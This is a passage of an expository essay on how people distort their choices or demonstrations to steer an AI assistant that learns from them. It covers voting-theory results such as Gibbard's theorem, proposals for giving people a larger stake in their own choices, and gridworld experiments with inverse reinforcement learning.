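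A person who considers all three splits equally likely should always be honest. Switching changes their expected payoff by an amount proportional to

(b − 1/3) − (a − b) − (a − 1/3) = 2(b − a),

which is never positive. An assistant that kept pulls secret would therefore remove much of the temptation among strangers. Colleagues who have eaten together for years can often predict each other's orders anyway.

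#### Breaking ties in a fixed order

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an almost identical example in which ties go to whichever option comes first in the alphabet. One voter picks a, another picks b, and the third prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes for c, the tie goes to a, her least favorite, so she votes for b.

Under random ties, the people who could gain are spread evenly over the six rankings, but under a fixed order, they all have the arm that wins ties as their last choice. At w = 0, everyone with that last choice could gain, however little they like their second choice, and they again make up one third of the triangle. For other values of w, they could gain only if b − c > w × (a − b), and the same geometry gives the same share, 1/(3(1 + 2w)).

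### Distorted pulls that hurt or help the group

Asha's switch can lower or raise welfare, depending on how strongly the others feel. Suppose her colleagues are Bruno, who likes curry best, and Chloe, who likes salad best:

| | Noodles (arm 1) | Curry (arm 2) | Salad (arm 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bruno | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Welfare | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

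If all three are honest, the arms tie and expected welfare is 1.0, the average of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4. If Asha switches to curry, curry wins and welfare falls to 0.8. She and Bruno each get 0.4, up from an average of 1/3, while Chloe gets nothing. Salad, the best choice for the group, can no longer win. Nobody will undo the result, since Chloe can't change it and curry is Bruno's favourite.

Now suppose that Bruno cares much more about curry and Chloe cares somewhat less about salad:

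| | Noodles (arm 1) | Curry (arm 2) | Salad (arm 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bruno | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chloe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Welfare | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Honest pulls again produce a tie and an expected welfare of 1.0. If Asha switches to curry, welfare rises to 1.4, the best possible. Her gain is the same as before, and the assistant sees the same pulls in both groups, so it cannot tell from them whether her switch helped the group.

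These figures cover only the assistant's order. Asha's own lunch is also worth 0.1 less to her when she switches. At w = 1, this loss keeps her honest in both groups, which raises the first group's welfare by 0.2 and lowers the second group's by 0.4. Making distortion less attractive therefore doesn't always increase welfare.

Helpful switches are more typical than harmful ones when payoffs are random. A three-way tie always has an expected welfare of 1.0, because each person's payoffs add up to 1 and the three arms are therefore worth 3 in total. The arm Asha switches to is worth more than 1/3 to her and at least 1/3 to the colleague whose favourite it is. If payoffs are drawn uniformly from the triangle and w = 0, a person who gains by switching values their second choice at 7/18 on average. The colleague who likes that arm best values it at 11/18 on average, and the remaining colleague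 at 7/36. These add up to 43/36, or about 1.19, so a switch raises welfare by about a fifth on average when only one of the three considers switching.

#### Strategic voting in larger groups

Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, found something similar for plurality votes in which people start honestly and then revise their votes one at a time. Each person's payoff depends only on where they rank the winner. If all rankings are equally likely, strategic revision raises expected welfare by at least a constant amount, however many voters there are. When two options are nearly tied, people who voted for something else switch to whichever of the two they prefer, so the option that more people prefer wins.

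In one example, nine voters split equally among three options. The tie-break picks option 1, which five of the nine like least. When voters revise their votes, option 2 or 3 wins, depending on who moves first, and both give at least as much total welfare as option 1. But for some combinations of rankings, the welfare lost through strategic revision grows in proportion to the number of voters.

The average gain also depends on which preferences are common. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, say the assumption that all rankings are equally likely is widely criticised, and they study a different population. In terms of lunch, one large group ranks noodles, curry, salad, and an equally large group ranks curry, salad, noodles. Everyone else ranks salad first, and they split equally between noodles and curry for second place. With a large, even number of voters,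 strategic revision raises expected welfare if each large group makes up between a third and 40% of the population, and lowers it if each makes up more than 40%. With a large, odd number, it raises expected welfare in both cases. Because adding one voter can reverse the effect, the result is a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a real group. Kavner and Xia also say that earlier simulations and experiments with people were inconclusive about the effect on welfare.

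#### Distortion that achieves nothing

Several people may try to distort their choices at the same time. Suppose Asha ranks noodles first, then curry, then salad; Bruno ranks curry first, then salad, then noodles; and Chloe ranks salad first, then noodles, then curry. Each values their first choice at 0.5, their second at 0.4 and their third at 0.1, so every place has a welfare of 1.0. Each person would gain by switching to their second choice if nobody else switched. If all three switch, the vote is still a three-way tie, and each has given up 0.1 on their own lunch. If only Asha and Bruno switch, salad wins and Asha gets 0.1, less than the 1/3 she would have expected from a tie.

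Conitzer and Walsh list this kind of wasted effort among the drawbacks of strategic voting. Another is that people may abandon a popular option because they expect others to do so. If Asha, Bruno and Chloe all liked noodles best but each expected the other two to order curry, none of them could change the result alone. At w = 0, none would lose by ordering curry either, so curry could keep winning. Any positive w prevents this, because a person whose pull can't affect the result does better by ordering the lunch they like.

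### Gibbard's theorem for rules without chance

Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that only trivial rules for combining pulls can leave nobody with a reason to distort. His theorem is about game forms, which give each person a set of possible actions and assign an outcome to every combination of actions. A game form that has at least three possible outcomes and doesn't involve chance can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, only if it makes one person a dictator, who can bring about any of the possible outcomes alone.

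The best-known special case is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in a 1975 paper. It concerns rules that pick one winner from people's rankings of the options, without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of these properties: someone can gain by submitting a false ranking, one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or no more than two options can ever win.

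Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a ranking of three places, each place can win, and ranking honestly is always best for both of them. Each ranking Ana might submit leaves Ben a menu, which is the set of places he could get by varying his own ranking.

1. Ben always gets the place he likes best on the menu. Otherwise he would gain by submitting whatever ranking led to it.
2. Ana's favourite is always on the menu. Suppose it is noodles. Some pair of rankings makes noodles win. When Ben submits his half of that pair, Ana can get noodles by submitting hers, so her honest ranking must get her noodles too.
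3. Ana's menu for Ben depends only on her first choice. Suppose two of her rankings put noodles first, but only one leaves salad on the menu. If Ben likes salad best and noodles second, he gets salad after one ranking and noodles after the other. Ana would then gain by always submitting the one that leads to noodles.
4. No menu contains exactly two places. Suppose Ana ranks noodles, salad, curry, and Ben's menu is noodles and curry. If Ben ranks salad, curry, noodles, he gets curry. But if Ana copied his ranking, they would get salad, which she prefers to curry.
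5. The menus all have one place or all have three. Suppose Ana leaves only noodles when she puts noodles first, but all three places when she puts curry first. If she really ranks curry, noodles, salad and Ben wants salad, he gets it. She would do better to put noodles first.

If every menu has one place, that place is always Ana's favourite, so Ana is a dictator. If every menu has three places, Ben always gets his favourite, so Ben is a dictator.

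#### Why a pull is a vote

The theorem applies to the lunch program even though the program never asks anyone for a ranking. Suppose some program gave every person a dominant way to order, whatever their tastes. A machine could then ask people for their tastes and place those orders for them. Together, the machine and the program would form a voting rule under which honesty was always best, and by the theorem such a rule must be either a dictatorship or a choice between only two places.

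Any choice that someone makes only to influence the assistant is therefore a vote. The theorem applies to any method the assistant uses to turn choices into an action, because each method assigns an outcome to every combination of choices and so is a game form. The assistant may, for example, count pulls, add up inferred payoffs, correct for expected exaggeration or run the record through a neural network. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem in this way to people who demonstrate whole sequences of actions, if those people put little enough weight on what they earn while demonstrating.

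The theorem shows only that some person with some preferences will face a situation where their best choice depends on what others do. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how much harm it does. With three people, plurality rule, w = 0 and random payoffs, a given person faces such a situation about 7% of the time, and the distortion helps the group on average.

### When the assistant can use chance

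The 1973 theorem doesn't cover plurality rule with random tie-breaking, because a three-way tie leads to a lottery over arms. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the result to rules that use people's rankings to set each option's probability of winning. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended it to any kind of action, including pulls, as long as there are finitely many people, options and actions.

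The theorems describe the remaining rules using two simple types. Under a unilateral rule, only one person's choice can affect the outcome, and under a duple rule, only two fixed options can win. If a rule gives everyone a dominant strategy for every possible preference, and people play those strategies, it works like a lottery over rules of these two types.

Gibbard gives examples of both. In a random ballot, the assistant draws one person's ballot from a hat and picks that person's favourite, which is a lottery over unilateral rules. The assistant could also draw two options from a hat and use everyone's rankings to choose between them by majority vote, which is a lottery over duple rules. In either case, a false ranking can't help the person who submits it and could lead to an option they like less.

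The consent rule for Ana and Ben, which tosses a coin between noodles and salad unless both accept curry, also fits the theorem. The program could just as well toss the coin first and hide the result. It would then choose between noodles and curry on heads, or salad and curry on tails, picking curry only if both had accepted it. Each of these is a duple rule. The consent rule works because Ana has to answer without knowing how the coin landed. She would refuse curry if she knew it was heads and accept it if she knew it was tails.

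#### What honesty costs

Gibbard calls any lottery over unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. Conitzer and Walsh are milder and describe some of them as "perhaps not entirely unreasonable". For three people with random payoffs, the loss is modest. These are the average levels of welfare from the assistant's action when everyone chooses honestly:

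| Rule | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Pick an arm at random | 1.00 |
| Draw two arms, then take a majority vote | 1.25 |
| Draw one person's ballot | 1.28 |
| Plurality with random ties | 1.37 |

Plurality is the only rule in the table that people can exploit, and it does best. If one of the three votes for their second choice whenever that helps them and the others vote honestly, plurality's average rises slightly, to 1.38. A random ballot does worse because it ignores agreement. When two people want noodles and the other wants salad, it picks salad a third of the time.

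A random ballot can also miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Ana and Ben would both rather have curry than the even chance of noodles or salad that the ballot gives them. Gibbard proved that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule based on rankings makes honesty a dominant strategy for everyone. If the rule never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must be a lottery over dictators. If it also never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another, it must be an outright dictatorship.

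### What the theorems assume

Both theorems require that people could have any preferences. Requiring payoffs to add up to 1 doesn't rule out any preferences. Any set of payoffs that aren't all equal can be shifted so that the worst is zero and then rescaled to add up to 1, and neither step changes which lotteries the person prefers. Restricting people's preferences can make a difference. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of options on a line, such as tax rates, where people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Choosing the median of everyone's favourites is then strategyproof.

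The theorems also require a dominant strategy, which is a demanding standard. Plurality fails it, but meets a weaker standard in which people have no idea how the others will pull, because pulling for their favourite is then always best.

Some voting theorists have looked for rules too complicated for people to work out how to exploit. Conitzer and Walsh review many rules for which finding a useful false ranking is intractable in the worst case, at least when the number of options can grow. One is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. But in practice, one algorithm often found ways to exploit this rule quickly, even with hundreds of options. In a plurality vote over three arms, a person has only three pulls to compare.

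The theorems assume that people care only about the final outcome, and for a bandit this assumption matters most. When a pull also gets someone lunch, two pulls that lead to the same action by the assistant can give that person different payoffs, so the theorems no longer apply directly. But this doesn't make plurality strategyproof for every set of payoffs. The share of people who could gain by switching, 1/(3(1 + 2w)), shrinks as w rises but never reaches zero, because some people like their second choice almost as much as their favourite. Someone with payoffs of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 loses only 0.01 on their own lunch by switching to their second choice. If one of the other two people pulls that second choice and the other pulls this person's last choice, switching benefits this person until w reaches about 10.7.

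## Giving people a larger stake in their own choices

If people distort less when their own lunches matter more to them, one remedy is to raise those stakes. Fickinger and colleagues proposed this in their December paper, where they call an arrangement "collegial" if people earn a large enough part of their total payoff through their own actions rather than the assistant's. Above some value of the own-choice weight w, a person who pulls a less-liked arm loses more on that pull than the assistant could make up for. Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover people who care this much about their own pulls, so honesty can be a dominant strategy even when the assistant takes everyone's choices into account and picks from any number of arms.

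### The stake needed for a single choice

Suppose people score each arm in whole numbers from 0 to M, and each person pulls one arm. A favourite arm scores at least 1 more than any less-liked arm, so a person who distorts their pull loses at least w. They can gain at most M, by moving the assistant from an arm they score 0 to one they score M. Pulling the favourite arm is therefore the best choice whenever w is greater than M, whatever rule the assistant follows and whatever the others do. With scores out of five, this guarantee requires a person's own lunch to count more than five times as much as the program's.

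Whole-number payoffs help because they rule out small differences between arms. If payoffs can take any value up to M, a distorted pull loses the person at least w times the smallest gap between their favourite arm and a less-liked one. Choosing honestly is then certain to be better for them once w exceeds M divided by that gap. Fickinger and colleagues state both thresholds without a proof, but this argument is enough to prove them for a single pull.

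Asha values noodles at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. The gap between her top two choices is 0.1 and her highest payoff is 0.5, so a weight above 5 is enough. A weight of 4 is also enough, because even the worst order is worth 0.1 to her, so she can gain at most 0.4. No lower weight would cover every possible rule, since an odd enough program might switch from salad to noodles because she ordered curry. Under the three-person plurality vote, a weight of about 0.67 was enough.

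Someone who likes noodles and curry equally, and salad less, has no dominant strategy in that vote for any value of w. This person should pull curry if the others split over curry and salad, but should pull noodles if they split over noodles and salad. Both pulls are honest, because both arms are favourites. But the paper's claim that every mechanism becomes "straightforward" is true only for people with a single favourite.

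### Tasks with many steps

Fickinger and colleagues state their thresholds for people who demonstrate whole sequences of actions, but the thresholds are too low for that case. They define M as the highest payoff from one step, although a demonstration can affect the assistant's entire sequence. Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth 0 or 1, and w is 2. Since M is 1, the stated condition holds. But someone who gives up one point in their own demonstration loses only 2, and gains 10 if this moves the assistant from a sequence worth 0 to one worth 10. With whole-number payoffs, the safe threshold is M times the number of steps.

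Even this threshold is too low if actions have uncertain effects. If a detour has a 1% chance of losing someone one point, the expected loss is 0.01 points, which raises the threshold a hundredfold.

The smallest gap changes too. Imagine a two-step task with three possible routes, which pay 1 + 0, 0.5 + 0.49 and 0 + 0. Judged step by step, the highest payoff is 1 and the smallest gap below it is 0.5, so the stated threshold is 2. But the first two routes are worth 1 and 0.99 in total. A person who demonstrates the second route loses 0.01 × w and might gain a whole point, so only a weight above 100 is safe. The formula that works for any task is

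(best total − worst total) / (best total − next-best total).

It gives 0.4/0.1, or 4, for Asha's single pull. In Fickinger and colleagues' gridworld simulation, the strategic person became honest only when w exceeded about 100.

### Many pulls for each action by the assistant

The July paper gives people a larger stake in their own choices by letting them pull more often. Each person pulls T times and the assistant then acts once, with every pull counting as much as the assistant's action. Asha can get at most 0.5 from that action, and she loses at least 0.1 on each distorted pull. She therefore has no reason to make more than five distorted pulls, whether T is 6 or 600. Fickinger and colleagues state this as a theorem about the share of pulls that are honest. In the theorem, C is a person's highest payoff and the gap is the least they lose on a distorted pull. When T is greater than C /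 ((1 − s) × gap), being honest in less than a share s of pulls is always worse than being honest in all of them.

They then pair this with a rule that ignores occasional pulls. The assistant takes each person's most frequent arm as that person's vote and pulls the arm with the most votes. To change her vote, Asha would have to pull some other arm at least as often as noodles, so at least half her pulls would be distorted. That costs her at least T × gap / 2 and gains her at most C. Honesty pays when

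T > 2C / gap,

which for Asha means more than ten pulls.

The 2 appears because she can choose honestly in half of her pulls. If she chose once and ate the same lunch for T days, a distorted choice would spoil every lunch, and more than five days would be enough. The result also requires a rule this coarse, because a program that inferred payoffs from every slip, like the one Ana and Ben used, could respond to five distorted pulls out of a hundred.

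The derivation also assumes that the others don't react to what they see. Suppose Bruno and Chloe watch Asha's first order. If it is curry, they plan to order noodles from then on, and if it is anything else, they plan to order salad. Asha then loses 0.1 by ordering curry once and gains 0.4, however large T is. This behaviour would be strange, since Bruno and Chloe would give up many lunches they prefer, but a dominant strategy has to be best even against strange behaviour. Keeping all pulls secret until the assistant acts solves the problem.

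### How little the assistant gets to do

The condition requires each person to make more than ten pulls for every pull the assistant makes. With three people making eleven pulls each, the assistant makes one pull in 34. For the program to order lunch on 200 days, each colleague would first have to order on more than 2,000 days.

Much of this caution is unnecessary. In the three-person vote, a person with a gap of at least 0.1 can gain at most 0.117, which happens when their payoffs are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Giving each person three pulls is enough to keep all these people honest, because changing a vote then takes two distorted pulls, which loses the person at least 0.2. The assistant would then make one pull in ten.

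Whether even that is worthwhile depends on what happens while people are choosing. In the July model, they take turns operating one robot, and everyone lives with the result. For three people with random payoffs, an honest pull by one of them gives an average welfare of 1.28, and the winner of an honest vote gives 1.37. If each person makes ten honest pulls and the assistant then acts once, welfare averages 1.28 per round over the 31 rounds. If the assistant instead took over after one honest pull each, the average over the same 31 rounds would be 1.36.

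Taking over so early would lower w to 1/28, and about 31% of people could then gain by distorting in some situation. But when only one of the three considers distorting, average welfare goes up slightly. At least in this small case, the group loses more by keeping people honest than it would lose to distortion. The lunch office is different because each colleague eats only their own order until the program takes over. They eat well during the extra days but hardly ever get the joint order the office bought the program for.

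### Near-ties and small lies

The July paper adds that the voting rule becomes strategyproof for all payoffs as T goes to infinity. For any given person there is a T that is large enough, but no single T is large enough for everyone, because the gap between someone's two best arms can be as small as you like. The triangle of payoffs shows how many people are left over. Some rule could tempt anyone for whom a − c > w × (a − b), where a, b and c are their payoffs in descending order. For w of at least 1, the same geometry as before gives their share of the triangle as

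1 / (2w − 1).

That is about 5% at w = 10, and it falls below 1% only when w exceeds 50.

People with a larger stake in their own choices distort them only slightly. Since nobody can gain more than 1 from the assistant, nobody has reason to pull an arm that is worse than their favourite by more than 1/w. At w = 10, each pull therefore shows the assistant an arm within 0.1 of the person's best, which may be all the information it needs.

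A small lie can still change the result of a close vote. Suppose Asha is replaced by someone with payoffs of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, alongside the Bruno who only mildly prefers curry and the Chloe who values only salad. At w = 10, this person loses 0.1 by switching to curry but gains 0.107. Chloe gets nothing, and average welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.84.

Economists have run into the same difficulty with "partial verification", where a designer can catch a lie only if it is too far from the truth. Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a soft version of this, in which people lose more by telling bigger lies instead of being caught for certain. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012) proved in *Mechanism Design* that blocking big lies doesn't help with voting, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds when the only lie a voter can tell is to swap two neighbouring options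 in their ranking. A voter can turn any ranking into any other through a series of such swaps, without swapping the same pair twice, so if no single swap ever helps, no larger lie helps either. Asha's lie is a swap of this kind, and she loses less by it than by any other lie she could tell.

Caragiannis and colleagues had better results for a designer who has some chance of catching any given lie. If the designer can also pay people, and withhold the money from anyone caught, large enough payments make honesty the best choice under any rule. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025) examines which test to give each kind of person. The lunch program cannot test anyone, because it knows nothing about people's tastes except what they order.

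Another way to deal with near-ties is to measure the temptation to lie in votes instead of payoffs. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of an honest vote a person would need to do at least as well as with their best lie. In a three-person plurality vote, one extra copy is enough. With a second vote for noodles, Asha gets noodles, which she prefers to the curry she would get by lying. One extra vote is also enough for the person with payoffs of 0.45 and 0.44, because the measure doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

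With 101 voters, however, plurality requires fifty extra votes. The Borda rule requires only the number of options minus two, regardless of how many people vote, so a choice among three lunch places requires one extra vote. Berker and colleagues proved that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every option win can guarantee a lower number for electorates of all sizes. They consider voters who can put their effort into either working out a lie or driving like-minded neighbours to the polls. An assistant can't hand out extra votes for honesty, because it doesn't know who is being honest.

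### When honest pulls carry too little information

When the stakes are high enough for everyone to pull their favourite, the program still learns nothing about the curry that Ana and Ben would both accept. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that a demonstration reveals only one favourite. Raising w makes that information more reliable but adds nothing about how people value the other options.

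A larger stake can also block a rule that works only when people distort their choices. Suppose Ana and Ben each place one order, and the program applies the consent rule to them, treating an order for curry as a yes. If Ana expects Ben to order curry, ordering it too lowers the value of her own lunch by 0.2 × w and raises the value to her of the program's order from 0.3 to 0.4. She and Ben therefore both order curry if w is below 0.5. Above 0.5, they both order their favourites, and welfare from the program's order falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

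This is a known feature of settings where lying is costly. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) traces the economic literature on costly misreporting to Lacker and Weinberg (1989). Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives an example with a buyer, Beth, who wants crates of fresh or decent produce but not rotten produce. The seller, Pam, gains 20 from a sale and can disguise a crate with dyes and scents. It costs her 10 to make a rotten crate look decent or a decent one look fresh, and 30 to make a rotten one look fresh.

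If Beth accepts crates that look decent, Pam disguises the rotten ones as decent. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam disguises the decent ones as fresh but leaves the rotten ones alone, because disguising a rotten crate as fresh costs 30, which is more than the sale is worth. Beth then gets exactly the crates she wants, which she could not have done with any rule that gave Pam no reason to disguise anything.

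When people lose nothing by the act of lying, a designer never needs a rule that leads them to lie, because a rule that keeps them honest can achieve the same results. Kephart worked out when this still holds if lying itself leaves people worse off. If every lie is possible at some loss and no money changes hands, it is guaranteed only when each person loses the same amount from every lie. Pulls don't meet that condition, since people usually lose less by pulling a second choice than a last choice. A designer who considers only rules that make people pull their favourites may therefore miss better ones.

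Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, found a way to get more than favourites out of people while keeping the stakes low. They shrink each person's influence on the group's choice until a very small stake outweighs it. A lunch version could work like this:

1. Everyone submits a ranking of the three places.
2. Nine times out of ten, the program draws one place for the whole group at random, with better-scoring places more likely. It keeps the odds flat enough that no single ranking changes them much.
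3. One time in ten, it draws two places at random and gives each person whichever of the two they ranked higher.

The third step gives people a reason to rank their second and third choices honestly too, since any two places may come up. If ε measures how far one person's ranking can shift the odds in the second step, that shift can change the person's expected payoff by less than 2ε. In the third step, a false ranking lowers the expected payoff by at least the smallest gap between any two places, multiplied by 1/10 (the chance of reaching the third step) and 1/3 (the chance of drawing the pair in question). As in the collegial proposal, the limit on ε therefore depends on the smallest gap. If that gap is 0.1, people do better by ranking honestly as long as ε is at most 1/600.

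With three colleagues, odds that flat amount to picking a place at random. With 60,000 people, if the best place's average score were 0.1 higher than the others', the program would choose it about 99% of the time in the second step. Nissim and colleagues proved that the welfare lost per person shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of people. The method therefore suits a city better than an office. It still doesn't reveal how strongly people hold their preferences, because the third step rewards them only for giving the right order.

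### Unequal stakes

The designer can set w, but it also depends on the person. A colleague leaving next month cares about this week's lunches and hardly at all about next year's, so their w is high. A new employee who expects to stay for ten years has a low w. If both get the same number of pulls, the new employee has more reason to distort their choices.

Wealth also affects how large a stake people need. Fickinger and colleagues object to voting systems in which people pay to express strong preferences, because what someone is willing to pay depends on their wealth. Their own proposal avoids part of this problem, since multiplying all of a person's payoffs by ten changes neither side of the comparison, and people who feel everything more strongly therefore need no larger stake. But suppose a well-paid colleague with Asha's tastes can order curry to influence the program's record and then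 buy noodles down the street, and the expense feels like a payoff loss of 0.02. A distorted pull now loses this colleague 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the weight that keeps them honest in the three-person vote rises from 0.67 to 3.3. The people who can most easily afford a replacement lunch would have the most freedom to steer the program.

The December paper's real-world example depends on a different kind of stake, a person's reputation. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. They are probably right about the pranksters, but reputation also affects what people with no interest in the chatbot are willing to write. If Asha, Bruno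 and Chloe always ordered in front of a health-conscious boss, they might all choose salad. Those orders would be honest, since nobody placed them to sway the program, but the program would then order salads for a year when only Chloe wanted them.

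## Exaggerated demonstrations in a gridworld

A lunch order is a single choice, so a person can only distort it or leave it alone. Someone steering a robot across a floor makes dozens of choices in a row and can distort the whole path by a little or a lot. Fickinger and colleagues studied this kind of distortion in both of their 2020 papers, using a gridworld, a simulated floor where a robot moves one square at a time.

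### How an assistant learns from paths

In inverse reinforcement learning, an assistant infers a reward from someone's behaviour and then looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot copies an expert's turns, it has no turn to copy at a junction the expert never visited, but if it infers that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route from anywhere.

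Speed limits and stop signs are features of a route, and in a gridworld the features might be the colours of the squares. Under the definition in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a path's feature count is then the number of times it visits squares of each colour. The methods discussed here assume that each colour has a fixed value per visit. For someone who values green squares at 0.9, blue ones at 1 and red ones at 0, a path with ten visits to each colour is worth 19.

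A person's paths don't uniquely determine these values. If every colour were worth 0, all paths would be equally good, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which addresses this by applying the noisy-choice model to whole paths and finding the values that make the observed paths most likely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains how the search works. The assistant compares the feature counts in the demonstrations with the average counts that its current guess would produce. If the demonstrations contain more blue than that average, it raises its estimate of blue's value. It stops when the two sets of counts match.

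When several people pool their paths, the assistant uses feature matching to find a reward whose best behaviour, allowing for noise, has the same average features as those paths.

### Pulling the average

Suppose Alice and Bob each steer a cleaning robot for an hour, and the robot learns from them what share of its time to spend in the kitchen. Alice wants a share of 0.6 and Bob wants 0.2, and each is less happy the further the robot ends up from their ideal. If both steer honestly, the robot settles on the average, 0.4. But if Alice spends her whole hour in the kitchen, the average of 1.0 and 0.2 is 0.6, exactly what she wants. Bob can respond by staying out of the kitchen altogether. The robot's share in each case is:

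| | Bob steers honestly (0.2) | Bob exaggerates (0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice steers honestly (0.6)** | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Alice exaggerates (1.0)** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

When both exaggerate, the robot spends half its time in the kitchen. Neither can push it any further, because Alice already spends the whole hour there and Bob spends none of it. Alice had room to exaggerate by 0.4 and Bob by only 0.2, so the robot's share moves from 0.4 to 0.5, closer to her ideal and further from his. Alice therefore gains and Bob loses, whereas Ana and Ben both lost by hiding curry. Whether the pair as a whole is worse off depends on how fast people's dissatisfaction grows with distance from their ideal. The two distances add up to 0.4 whether both are honest or both exaggerate, but the squared distances add up to 0.08 when both are honest and 0.10 when both exaggerate.

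Exaggeration also destroys information. If Alice wanted 0.51 and Bob wanted 0, the robot would see the same two paths and settle on 0.5. It can learn from the paths only that one person wants more than 0.5 and the other wants less.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, studied larger groups in which people report points and a rule averages them. They assume that people want to minimise the squared distance between the result and their ideal. If all the ideals differ, then in every equilibrium at most one person reports a point short of the limit, and that person gets their ideal result. With ideals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the people at either end report 0 and 1, and the middle person reports 0.2 to bring the average to 0.4. A rule that took the median would also have chosen 0.4, without anyone exaggerating.

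Alice's plan requires her to know what Bob will do. If each knows only that the other's ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the equilibrium Li and colleagues found, Alice acts at 0.7 and Bob at 0, so the robot settles on 0.35. In a group of ten with equal influence, an average of nine people act at 0 or 1. The rest act ten times as far from 0.5 as their ideal is. Someone who wants 0.46 acts at 0.1, because they expect the other nine to average 0.5 and they control only a tenth of the result.

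#### When the hour itself matters

People with less influence exaggerate more in this model because their own paths earn them nothing. That changes if Alice also cares about how clean the kitchen gets during her own hour. Suppose her dissatisfaction with that hour is the squared distance from 0.6, multiplied by the own-choice weight w. If Bob is honest, a short calculation shows that she exaggerates by

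0.4 / (1 + 4w).

At w = 1 she acts at 0.68 instead of 1.0. With 99 honest people like Bob, she exaggerates by only 0.004 at w = 1, because exaggerating would spoil her own hour and she has only a hundredth of the say in the result. At w = 0 she would exaggerate as much as she could in either group.

However, no finite weight makes her completely honest. Deviating slightly from her ideal leaves her almost no worse off, and it always shifts the robot's behavior slightly toward what she wants. The weights that guaranteed honesty for a lunch order relied on a gap between the best choice and the next best. There is no such gap for a share of time, because it can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

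### Finding the strategic path

The calculation that told Alice to act at 1.0 works for any number of people and features. If N people each contribute one path, a person who wants the average to match their ideal should aim for

N × (own ideal features) − (sum of the others' features).

For Alice this is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. For Bob, if Alice is honest, it is 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is impossible, so he goes to 0. On a coloured floor, the target might similarly require more blue squares than there are steps, or a negative number of red ones, so the person has to take the achievable path closest to it.

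Fickinger and colleagues find it with a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that minimises a sum of squares subject to linear constraints. The program solves for the probability that the robot is on a given square at a given step and makes a given move, rather than listing paths. The constraints fix where the robot starts and require it to begin each step wherever the previous move left it. The program minimises the squared distance between the expected feature counts and the target. When people also care about their own demonstrations, it adds w times the reward they earn while steering and looks for the best balance between that reward and the distance.

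Working with probabilities keeps the problem small. A grid of 30 squares with 40 steps and five possible moves gives 6,000 unknowns, compared with about 10^28 possible sequences of moves.

The method comes from research on teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used nearly the same trade-off for one person and one robot. The person chose a path whose features resembled those the robot would expect from someone with that person's true preferences. In the study's navigation task, a person who simply maximised reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a person teaching the robot visited both good areas. When the game includes a second person, the same mathematics gives a path that offsets the other person's demonstration.

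### The gridworld experiment

In the July paper, the floor measures 5 by 6 squares and has three features. Two simulated people each demonstrate one 40-step path from the bottom left corner. The robot pools the two paths, infers a single reward and follows the best path for that reward. One person is strategic and values the three features at (0.9, 1, 0), while the other always demonstrates honestly.

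The strategic person did best with the honest path when paired with someone with values (1, 0, 0), but the solver found a different path when the other person's values were (0, 0, 1). This makes sense because, in the first pairing, the other person's favourite feature is one that the strategic person values at 0.9, so a robot that gives way to the other person still serves the strategic person well. In the second pairing, the strategic person places no value on the other person's favourite feature, and so has far more reason to interfere.

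In the December paper, Fickinger and colleagues varied the own-choice weight. Once the weight passed about 100, the solver returned the honest path, and the two people got significantly more welfare from the robot's path.

That number depends on how features are measured, so it doesn't mean that a demonstration must matter a hundred times as much as the robot's action. The program weighs the reward the person earns while steering against a squared distance in features, which has different units. If Fickinger and colleagues had measured features as shares of the forty steps instead of counting visits, all rewards would have been 40 times smaller and all squared distances 1,600 times smaller. The solver would then have switched to the honest path at a weight of about 2.5, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

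The experiment supports the general claim that a large enough stake in one's own path can restore honesty. It does so here, though not for Alice, because the simulated people have no ideal share of blue squares and always want more. Their best path is therefore at the edge of what is possible, and even a slight departure from it causes a loss proportional to its size.

### Distance in features and payoff

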